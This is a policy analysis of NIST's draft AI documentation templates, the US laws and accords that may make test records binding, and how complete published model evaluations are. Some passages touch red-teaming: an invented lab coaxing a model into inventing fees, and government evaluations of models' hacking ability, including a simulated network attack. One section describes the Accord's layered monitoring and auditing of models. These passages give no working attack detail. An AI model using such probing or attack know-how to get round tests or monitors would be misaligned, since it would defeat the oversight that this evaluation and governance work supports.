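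NIST also requires a risk analysis when the public record links a dataset or similar datasets to harm, but only recommends one for a model in the same position. It requires a version identifier and a release date for any dataset that outsiders can access, and only recommends them for models. Model documents will usually need to include the version anyway, because they must identify the model and developers can rarely do that without giving its version.

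Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain why models are treated more leniently. The difference could help readers of test reports, because a developer who lists an evaluation dataset under 6.1.1 has to document it with the dataset profile, which includes validation. But the developer may relax those requirements for information it doesn't have or can't reveal.

### Two documents that both conform

The gap between the least and the most that a conforming document can contain is easiest to see in an invented example. A firm trains a small language model, BillTalk, and sells it to utilities. Its shortest document under the default profile might have six entries:

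- **1.1 Identifier:** BillTalk
- **1.2 Description:** Language model with 8 billion parameters; text in, text out
- **1.6.1 Version:** 2.1
- **1.12 Documentation version:** 1
- **2.1 Intended task:** Answering customers' questions about utility bills
- **3.1 License:** A link to the terms of sale

The firm has set no date for retiring the model, and the model's license doesn't require customers to credit anyone, so the firm needs no other entries. It could even leave out the intended task, since the name and version would be enough under the base template.

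The firm could instead keep those six entries and fill in every evaluation field:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 6.1 | Staff put billing questions to the model; a clerk marks an answer wrong if any amount, date or fee in it is false |
| 6.1.1 | Question set Q-3, with 1,200 questions and its own document; used as a benchmark of common customer questions |
| 6.2 | A named laboratory with online access tried 200 times to make the model invent a fee and succeeded 11 times |
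| 6.3 | Amounts due: 784 of 800 correct (98%); late fees: 344 of 400 correct (86%) |
| 6.4 | Weak on late fees; tests took place in May 2026 |
| 6.5 | 1,128 of 1,200 correct (94%) |
| 6.5.1 | Answering customers' questions about utility bills |
| 6.5.2 | 88% correct after staff reworded the same questions |
| 6.5.3 | 95% interval from 92.7% to 95.3%; a second run scored 93.5% |
| 6.6 | A customer may pay a fee that doesn't exist; about one late-fee answer in seven contains an error |

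The record checklist gives very different scores to the two documents.

| Checklist item | Six-entry document | Document with every evaluation field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model, version, date | Partial: model and version | Complete |
| 2. Test items | Missing | Complete |
| 3. Prompts, tools, settings | Missing | Missing |
| 4. Scoring rule and grader | Missing | Complete |
| 5. Runs and exclusions | Missing | Partial: two runs, but nothing on exclusions |
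| 6. Score and uncertainty | Missing | Complete |
| 7. Tester and access | Missing | Partial: the laboratory, but not the firm's own testers |
| 8. Limits | Missing | Complete |
| **Result** | **0 complete, 1 partial, 7 missing** | **5 complete, 2 partial, 1 missing** |

With the longer document, the water company could let BillTalk answer questions about amounts due and send questions about late fees to a clerk. The company would learn only the model's purpose from the shorter one.

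No field in the profile mentions prompts or temperature, though a careful developer could describe them under 6.1 or add a field. NIST's benchmark guide covers those settings well but doesn't clearly cover the tester's identity, which the templates partly cover. A developer who followed both the guide and the templates would satisfy most of the checklist but wouldn't have to report which results the evaluator excluded.

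One reason to accept the six-entry document is that the same template has to serve both a university that shares an untested research model and a company that sells to hospitals. NIST also notes that superficial documentation may earn more trust than none, and strict rules might drive small developers away from a voluntary standard. But a buyer may take a claim of conformity as a sign that somebody tested the model.

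NIST could easily reduce that danger by requiring field 6 and accepting "no tests" as an entry. It already lets authors fill in the dataset profile's annotation field by stating that nobody annotated the data.

### How a recommendation can become a requirement

Anyone may write a profile that adapts the templates to a field, a type of model, a level of risk or a region. The profile can add fields and conditions, and raise a root field from optional to recommended or required. It can't lower the status of a root field or contradict the base template. For example, Amironesei and Dunietz write that a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would not.

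An association of water utilities could write a profile that requires methodology, results and confidence intervals, and could add required fields for prompts, settings, exclusions and the firm's own testers. Both BillTalk's six-entry document and the longer one would then fail, though the longer one would satisfy the whole checklist once the firm added the missing details.

The association would have to word its conditions carefully. NIST lets a profile require a subfield only when the developer has filled in the field above it. If the association required confidence intervals only in documents that report results, the six-entry document would still pass, and a firm with poor results would have another reason not to publish any.

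NIST points out that the operator of a certification scheme can also treat a profile's recommendations as requirements, without changing the profile. If a scheme did this with the default profile, BillTalk's firm would have to publish its methodology and results and fill in the recommended fields on design, training, maintenance and governance to earn a certificate. Confidence intervals and outside tests would stay optional unless the scheme required them.

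A developer may also claim conformity to the base template alone, or to a profile less strict than the default one. NIST requires each claim to identify the template or profile it is based on, and a buyer should check this before relying on the claim.

### Thorough, but also judicious and current

NIST lists eight qualities that a public document should have, and recognizes that they conflict. One conflict it names is between informativeness and judiciousness, which means including only information that is useful to the public and fit for release. If BillTalk's firm published the 11 prompts that made the model invent a fee, buyers could judge how serious the flaw was, but pranksters could copy the prompts.

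A more thorough document is also harder to keep current. When the firm releases BillTalk 2.2, nearly every entry in its evaluation table may be out of date, while the six-entry document needs little more than a new version number. NIST recommends having documentation for the latest version and stating when the developer last updated any information gathered after release. It also suggests dividing documents into parts that staff can replace separately.

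Long documents can also confuse non-experts, and they take more work to write. A developer can publish different versions for different readers, but then has to maintain them all. NIST recommends publishing a version that software can read alongside one for people, as Hugging Face had requested for test results.

The remaining conflict concerns staff time. NIST advises developers to start documenting before a model is finished and to share the work among specialists, coordinated by a "documentarian". This produces better records but can burden a small team.

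NIST leaves all these decisions to the organization, which should make them according to its context and objectives. That is reasonable for length and cost, but it works less well for unfavorable results, because the seller's objectives may include hiding them. A critic can cite NIST's definition of judiciousness against such an omission, since a poor score on late fees is relevant to buyers and NIST does not list embarrassment as a reason for leaving information out.

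### Changes since the 2025 outline

NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) recommended that organizations fill in every field in the templates. It did not label fields "required" or "optional", and NIST asked reviewers what should be compulsory. The July 2026 draft makes a few fields compulsory and most of the base template optional, so the base template recommends reporting on evaluation less strongly than the outline did.

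| Topic | September 2025 outline | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of models | Developers should provide it | Optional in the base template, recommended in the default profile |
| Detailed fields | Examples in appendices | Default profiles, to which developers can claim conformity |
| Confidence intervals | Part of the evaluation metrics | A separate, optional field |
| Third-party evaluation | No field | An optional field |
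| Methodology | No separate field | A recommended field |
| Legal reasons to omit information | It is "legally compromising" | It is "legally impermissible" |

The last change is small but useful. A company might consider a bad test result legally compromising because a customer could cite it in a lawsuit, but the company would find it much harder to argue that the law forbids publishing the result.

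Business groups had asked for less disclosure. In its *Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Extended Outline* (2025), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed different levels of detail for regulators, business customers and the public, with plain overviews for the public. It also argued that the outline would expose trade secrets, and that even the European Union's AI Act lets companies describe private training datasets in general terms. It wanted NIST to compare its template with existing requirements so that companies wouldn't have to do the same work twice.

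The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) thought the model template struck the right balance but asked for less prescriptive language. It wanted NIST to remove algorithm types, model size and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose for training) from the template. It also warned that detailed documentation of training data could violate licenses and lead to lawsuits.

NIST partly accommodated the business groups. It kept the items that the Chamber wanted to remove but made them optional, and it allowed developers to describe a confidential dataset in general terms. It did not create separate templates for different audiences. The draft's appendix on how it relates to other international AI standards has only a heading so far.

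The secrecy argument doesn't explain why evaluation became optional, because both letters concentrated on training data and model design and neither asked NIST to make test results optional. NIST says the base template has to be as flexible as possible, but that reason would equally support a required field that accepted "no tests" as an answer.

NIST accepted comments on the July draft until September 16, 2026. Its requests included filled-in examples, trials of the templates, and opinions on the status of each field. NIST said submissions would enter the public record, but it does not appear to have posted any by early December. The letters from the two business groups concern the outline, not the July draft.

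No version later than the July 2026 draft appears to have come out. NIST has described the next revision as "possibly final". The July draft still lacks an introduction and a bibliography, and the numbering of the model profile skips 1.4 and 1.8. Because the numbering could change, a contract that uses the draft's field numbers should cite the draft by date.

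## Who has to follow the guidance

A private company has to follow NIST's AI guidance only if a law or contract requires it or the company has promised to. Few lawmakers have referred to the guidance, and those in Texas and Colorado cited the 2023 framework or the 2024 generative AI profile. Both recommend documenting tests in less detail than NIST's later guidance does. Most of the later documents are still drafts, so their wording may change after a law cites them.

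| Source of the duty | Who it covers | NIST text it names | What they record | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | None in the testing requirement | Compliance with minimum practices, including testing | The agency stops using the system |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | Suppliers of language models to agencies | None | Model cards; bias tests if the agency asks | The agency can end the contract |
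| Texas AI act | Developers and deployers | Generative AI profile, as part of a defense | Enough to prove the defense | Fines of up to $200,000 per violation, or more if it continues |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | AI RMF | A risk management program | Fines under consumer law |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None; "national standards" in general | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
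| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | None; similar general wording | Similar documents | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers who volunteer | None | Undisclosed | No penalty in the order |
| White House Accord | Six companies | None in published accounts | Internal controls and audits | No legal penalty |

### Federal agencies and their suppliers

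The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, writes memoranda that the agencies must follow. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, which the National Law Review describes as those in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

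Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, monitor it afterwards and keep it under human oversight. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, which gave them until April 2026. An agency can waive a requirement, but it must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly. If a system performs badly, the agency must be ready to stop using it until it complies, and must give it up if its risks can't be properly mitigated.

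A federal agency that wants to use a chatbot to decide which households qualify for help with their water bills has to test the chatbot first. If the agency has no access to the underlying model, M-25-21 lets it question the chatbot and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The testing requirement doesn't specify what form the record must take, so the agency could leave out the model's version and the number of runs.

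A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Under it, agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to a product they have already bought.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memo M-26-04, added rules for buying language models in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and every new solicitation for one must include contract terms requiring this. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the memo in May.

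An agency must ask each vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

OMB notes that these cards often include benchmark scores but doesn't require the scores. An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, may also request the results and methods of bias tests, benchmark scores for accuracy or honesty, the model's standing instructions, and the kinds of output that its filters block.

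The optional requests cover part of item 3 on the record checklist because they ask for standing instructions, which are part of the prompt. NIST's documentation templates have no field for these instructions. Neither the compulsory nor the optional requests mention the test date, the number of runs, exclusions or uncertainty. A reseller may not have the developer's test records, and OMB tells agencies to allow for this.

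M-26-04 does not name any NIST document. It also excludes standards and test methods that agencies develop for general use, a category that includes most of NIST's AI work. An agency that wants its vendors to follow NIST's benchmark guide has to write that requirement into the contract.

Under the memo, agencies should make the documentation requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules don't apply to national security systems or to models that an agency gets under a free open-source license. They expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

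### Texas and Colorado

Texas gives NIST's generative AI profile a direct legal role. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or crime, or discriminating unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days after receiving notice to fix a violation. Fines are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be fixed, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

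A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. Red-teaming and customer complaints count whether or not the company follows the profile, but an internal review counts only if the company also "substantially complies" with the latest version of the profile or another recognized framework. Following the profile can therefore protect a company, and the act doesn't penalize anyone merely for ignoring it.

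Substantial compliance is hard to define for a document of 212 suggestions with no pass mark. A company might argue that it carried out the 60 actions relevant to its product, and the attorney general might answer that the company skipped the only one that would have prevented the harm. A company that hopes to use the defense should keep a dated list of the actions it took and its reasons for omitting the others, although NIST doesn't ask for one.

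A company may also need some records earlier in a case, when the attorney general investigates a complaint. The office can demand the metrics the company uses to evaluate its system and any limitations it knows of. The act doesn't require the company to have calculated the uncertainty of those metrics.

Because the Texas act refers to the profile's "most recent version", NIST can change the defense without a vote in Texas. If NIST removes the material on harmful bias in response to the AI Action Plan, a company could comply with the profile while doing less about discrimination, though the act would still forbid intentional discrimination.

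Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI relied on NIST more heavily. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing. As passed, it required deployers to have a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. It also gave a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation while otherwise complying with one of those frameworks. The attorney general could treat violations as deceptive trade practices.

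Colorado's legislature postponed the 2024 act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 it appears to have replaced the act with a narrower law on automated decisions, which is due to take effect in January 2027 and does not require a risk management program. A company that built its program around the AI RMF because of the 2024 act may still find the program useful, but Colorado may not accept it as a defense.

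### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could cite NIST's guidance in that explanation, but the law doesn't name the guidance, and a developer could describe an approach that makes little use of it.

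The developer must also follow its own framework. If it commits there to reporting a confidence interval for every benchmark, as NIST recommends, and then stops, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. A developer that made no such commitment faces no penalty for the same omission. The law thus makes voluntary guidance enforceable against developers that commit to it in detail, which gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague.

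Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries cover parts of items 6 and 7 on the checklist. The developer may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

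New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it largely in line with SB 53, including the question about developers' use of recognized standards. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and could eventually press them for more specific answers about the standards they use.

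The federal government has tried to limit such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considers an undue burden on AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general override.

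### Executive Order 14409 and the undisclosed framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

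NIST has a minor part in this. The agencies in charge consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the benchmarking process, and NIST's part in it, as particularly relevant to people who work on standards. But the order doesn't name any NIST document or specify what evaluators should record. Readers without security clearance can't expect to see the test items or the scoring rule, and perhaps not even the score.

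The agencies finished the framework for developers by August 1. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House still had not published it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for it on September 1 and received 132 pages from the White House science office about two weeks later. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said that "almost nothing is revealed" in them because officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance.

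On October 30 the government refused to release another 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the official letter. The pages include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited national security, among other grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the seven-page document refers to NIST's guidance, or whether a developer who follows that guidance would have the records the government wants.

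Besides objecting to the secrecy, Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch set up the process without legal authority and is now choosing which companies can release their products (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The order gives some support to the opposite view, because it says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

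A developer may still feel it has little choice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses the institutions behind it, including a government-run review period. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that knows this may join the voluntary review rather than risk the consequences of declining.

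Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the framework's rules, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Small developers who haven't seen the framework can't prepare for it the way they can prepare their records for NIST's benchmark guide, which they can download.

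The government had tested models by agreement before the executive order. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft submitted models to NIST's center for advanced AI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service says NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to models before and after their release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

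The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more public role for NIST. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It recommends that government-funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners, which currently have no public criteria. Those qualifications would determine who gets early access to a model, but they wouldn't necessarily improve the records of how anyone tested it.

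### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

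The Accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to these at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
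| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not tested anything yet.

None of these accounts mentions NIST guidance, and the companies will write the standards due in January themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House calling them "minimum internal standards for internal controls". A company could base its standards on NIST's benchmark guide or misuse guidelines. If all six companies did so, outsiders could compare their records, but the companies could equally write six unrelated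 standards.

The Accord is least specific about auditors. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, complains that it doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by giving an experienced laboratory full access to its model for three months, or by hiring the firm that designed its controls and letting it assess only a few of them.

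Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they excluded. These disclosures would cover item 7 on the checklist and parts of items 5 and 8. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would gain from a rule that only qualified assessors may do the work. The criticism is still sound, because a board that reads "the auditor found no serious problems" can't judge the finding without knowing what the auditor examined.

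Professional bodies may supply some of the missing rules. The AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, recently announced a joint service that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of agents. If a signatory's board or customers required such a service, its terms could affect the company's records more than the Accord does.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but a signatory that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

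### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which NIST is also part of. The regulator could block dangerous models, a power NIST has never had.

The three proposals differ in how much they would settle in advance. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so someone would have to decide which test results justify approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see records that a developer would never publish. A regulator under any of the three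 might borrow from NIST's drafts because it would need evaluation methods quickly.

The Congressional Research Service lists two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would outline transparency and security tests for frontier models.

### Lawsuits, contracts and industry frameworks

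NIST's guidance can also matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. Courts often admit voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would do. If the seller of the meter-reading program kept only the three-entry record and thousands of customers received wrong bills, the water company's lawyer could show the jury NIST's advice on documenting test conditions. The seller could answer that few of its competitors followed that advice.

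Neither argument would settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry hadn't adopted radios. Following common practice is therefore not a complete defense, and neither is following NIST's guidance. For AI, this pressure is still mostly a prediction. Nagle (2026), in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, reports a November 2026 lawsuit that cites the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. Such a case could put developers' test records before a judge, whether or not the nonprofits win.

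The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive advertising, so a company that falsely claims it "follows the NIST AI RMF" may face more legal risk than one that never mentions NIST. But such a claim is hard to prove false because the framework is flexible.

A contract is the most direct way for an ordinary buyer to get a full test record. The water company doesn't need a new law, because it can refuse to buy without the record. It should list the records it wants instead of asking for "compliance with NIST guidance", which even a thin record might satisfy. If the seller fails to deliver them, the company can use the ordinary remedies for breach of contract. A small utility may have less success with the developer of a leading language model, because the developer sells on standard terms.

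In insurance, the clearest evidence concerns insurers' own use of AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and many states have since issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written program for their AI systems, which insurers may base on the AI RMF "in whole or in part". Regulators may also ask how an insurer validated and tested a system. Insurers that must produce such records may begin to expect them from their software suppliers.

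In February 2026 the Treasury Department released a similar document for banks, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which an industry group developed with financial institutions. It adapts NIST's framework into 230 control objectives, which are easier to check than NIST's broad outcomes. The framework is voluntary, but a bank that adopts it may require its suppliers by contract to meet some of the objectives.

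### Should the guidance become binding?

In Executive Order 14409, President Trump makes the main political argument for keeping AI testing voluntary. He credits American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and promises to work with companies instead. NIST says it doesn't prescribe methods because the field is changing too quickly, which is also a reason not to require particular methods by law.

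Even people who want stricter audits worry about cost. Desai warns that assessments will leave gaps across the market if they become too expensive for smaller developers. Voluntary cooperation has given the government access to models that it had no legal power to demand. If NIST began to fine the companies whose models it tests, they might stop volunteering and tell it less.

The Congressional Research Service, which takes no side on binding rules, warns that the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It suggests that Congress consider whether safety and security concerns justify federal requirements for testing some models before release. The sponsors of the MONITOR Act have already concluded that they do.

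Others want evidence that outsiders can check. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. Neither asks Congress to make NIST's guides law, but a secret or optional record wouldn't satisfy either.

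Much of the disagreement disappears if the rule covers only records, such as the model's version and any excluded runs, and not testing methods. These records take little work to write down once the test is over. NIST wouldn't have to enforce the rule, since California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and federal agencies enforce their own contracts.

Lawmakers would still have to decide whom to cover. A utility that buys a billing chatbot can demand test records before it pays. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack carried out with a frontier model have no contract with its developer and can't demand records, so the case for a legal duty is much stronger there. Texas and Colorado refer to NIST in laws that cover many ordinary businesses, but the laws for the largest developers don't mention it.

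## Do published evaluations contain what the guidance asks for?

Few evaluators have to follow NIST's guidance, so most published results show what evaluators record voluntarily. The largest body of evidence is the Evaluation Cards database by Reuel and colleagues, which collects results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. In mid-2026 it held 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models are overrepresented.

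The researchers checked whether each entry included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, they looked only for the temperature and the limit on answer length. For agents, they also looked for the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work.

| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| All the basic settings | At least one missing from 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
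| Limit on answer length | Missing from 95.6% |
| Temperature | Missing from 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan and limits, for agents | Missing from 100% |
| Documentation of the benchmark itself | A median of 10.7% of 28 fields filled in |
| Results from more than one party | Only one party reported results for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |

The database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Readers can't always consult an outside evaluator's entry instead, because developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

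These figures describe the shared public record, which doesn't include everything developers have published. A developer may give the temperature setting in a footnote to a long report, and whoever copies the score to a leaderboard may leave it out. Readers of the leaderboard then lack the setting, but the developer isn't necessarily to blame.

The 10.7% figure, about three fields out of 28, needs more caution. The project takes many of its benchmark details from automatically generated summaries, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably has no summary. The project also created one of the 28 fields itself, for maintenance status, and nobody had filled it in.

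Missing settings matter most when scores disagree. In 181 cases, several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The researchers applied that threshold to every benchmark without allowing for sampling error, so some of the differences are probably due to chance, and a reader can't tell which ones without the settings.

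Reuel and colleagues' software gathers whatever is already public and displays warnings about what is missing. They chose this approach over another form for evaluators to fill in because developers and evaluators have made little use of earlier forms. A researcher sees a list of absent settings, while a policymaker sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards give no grades or pass marks. The coalition behind the project has since worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on making benchmark results reproducible (Ghosh, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*, 2026).

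A developer can also mislead readers through its choice of benchmarks, even if it documents each score perfectly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models released two months earlier. When CAISI ran its own set of benchmarks, fixed in advance and including some that aren't public, the model was about eight months behind. None of the eight checklist items covers benchmarks a developer ran but didn't report.

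### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI, NIST's center for advanced AI, publishes evaluations of named models, so its reports can be held to NIST's guidance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

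One result is a score of 75.3 ± 2.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent fixes real bugs in software projects.

| Checklist item | CAISI's record of the SWE-Bench Verified result |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, version, date | Partial: GLM-5.2 in a compressed version (FP8), but no test date |
| 2. Test items | Partial: 489 problems, without saying which of the original 500 it left out |
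| 3. Prompts, tools, settings | Partial: the agent software and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens; "developer-recommended settings" for temperature, without the value |
| 4. Scoring rule and grader | Partial: automatic test cases, but an unclear rule |
| 5. Runs and exclusions | Missing |
| 6. Score and uncertainty | Complete |
| 7. Tester and access | Complete: CAISI, running the downloaded model on its own servers |
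| 8. Limits | Partial: a warning that its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', with likely reasons |
| **Result** | **2 complete, 5 partial, 1 missing** |

That is far better than the typical entry in Reuel and colleagues' database. CAISI also checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two other benchmarks, and states which safety filters were on during each group of tests.

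The scoring rule is unclear because CAISI has described it in two ways. The GLM-5.2 report from July defines the score as the percentage of relevant test cases that the agent's code passed, while the DeepSeek evaluation from May defines it as the percentage of tasks solved. A repair that passes nine of ten test cases would score 90% under the first definition and 0% under the second. Yet GPT-5.5 scores 81% in both reports, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

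Readers can infer some of the missing details from the error bars. If CAISI tried each of the 489 problems once and counted the ones solved, the standard error would be √(0.753 × 0.247/489), or 2.0 percentage points. This matches the report, so CAISI probably did that. The same table gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.6 ± 2.8, which would fit about 250 problems. CAISI may have tested DeepSeek's model on only half the benchmark, but readers shouldn't have to work this out for themselves.

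The table doesn't explain the "±" either. A chart of the same results labels its error bars as standard errors, so a 95% margin would be almost 4 points. CAISI had used "±" for 95% intervals in the DeepSeek evaluation.

For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, printed it in full, and disclosed that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% with the prompt on OTIS-AIME, a set of 30 competition problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97.1%, so GLM-5.2 would have ranked below it without the prompt.

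DeepSeek's mathematics scores match those CAISI published before GLM-5.2 came out, so CAISI probably didn't use Z.ai's prompt for DeepSeek's model. Giving each model the prompt that suits it is a reasonable way to measure capability, but CAISI should have stated which prompt each model received. CAISI did disclose the effect of Z.ai's prompt, so readers can see that the ranking is fragile.

Results can also change between reports. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. The difference is about two standard errors, so it could be chance, but a change in settings is at least as likely. The later assessment doesn't mention the earlier score.

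The Kimi K3 assessment gives fewer settings than the GLM-5.2 report but more detail about its runs and limitations. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI note that the network had no active defenders, didn't penalize actions that would set off alarms, and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker. They also warn that their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

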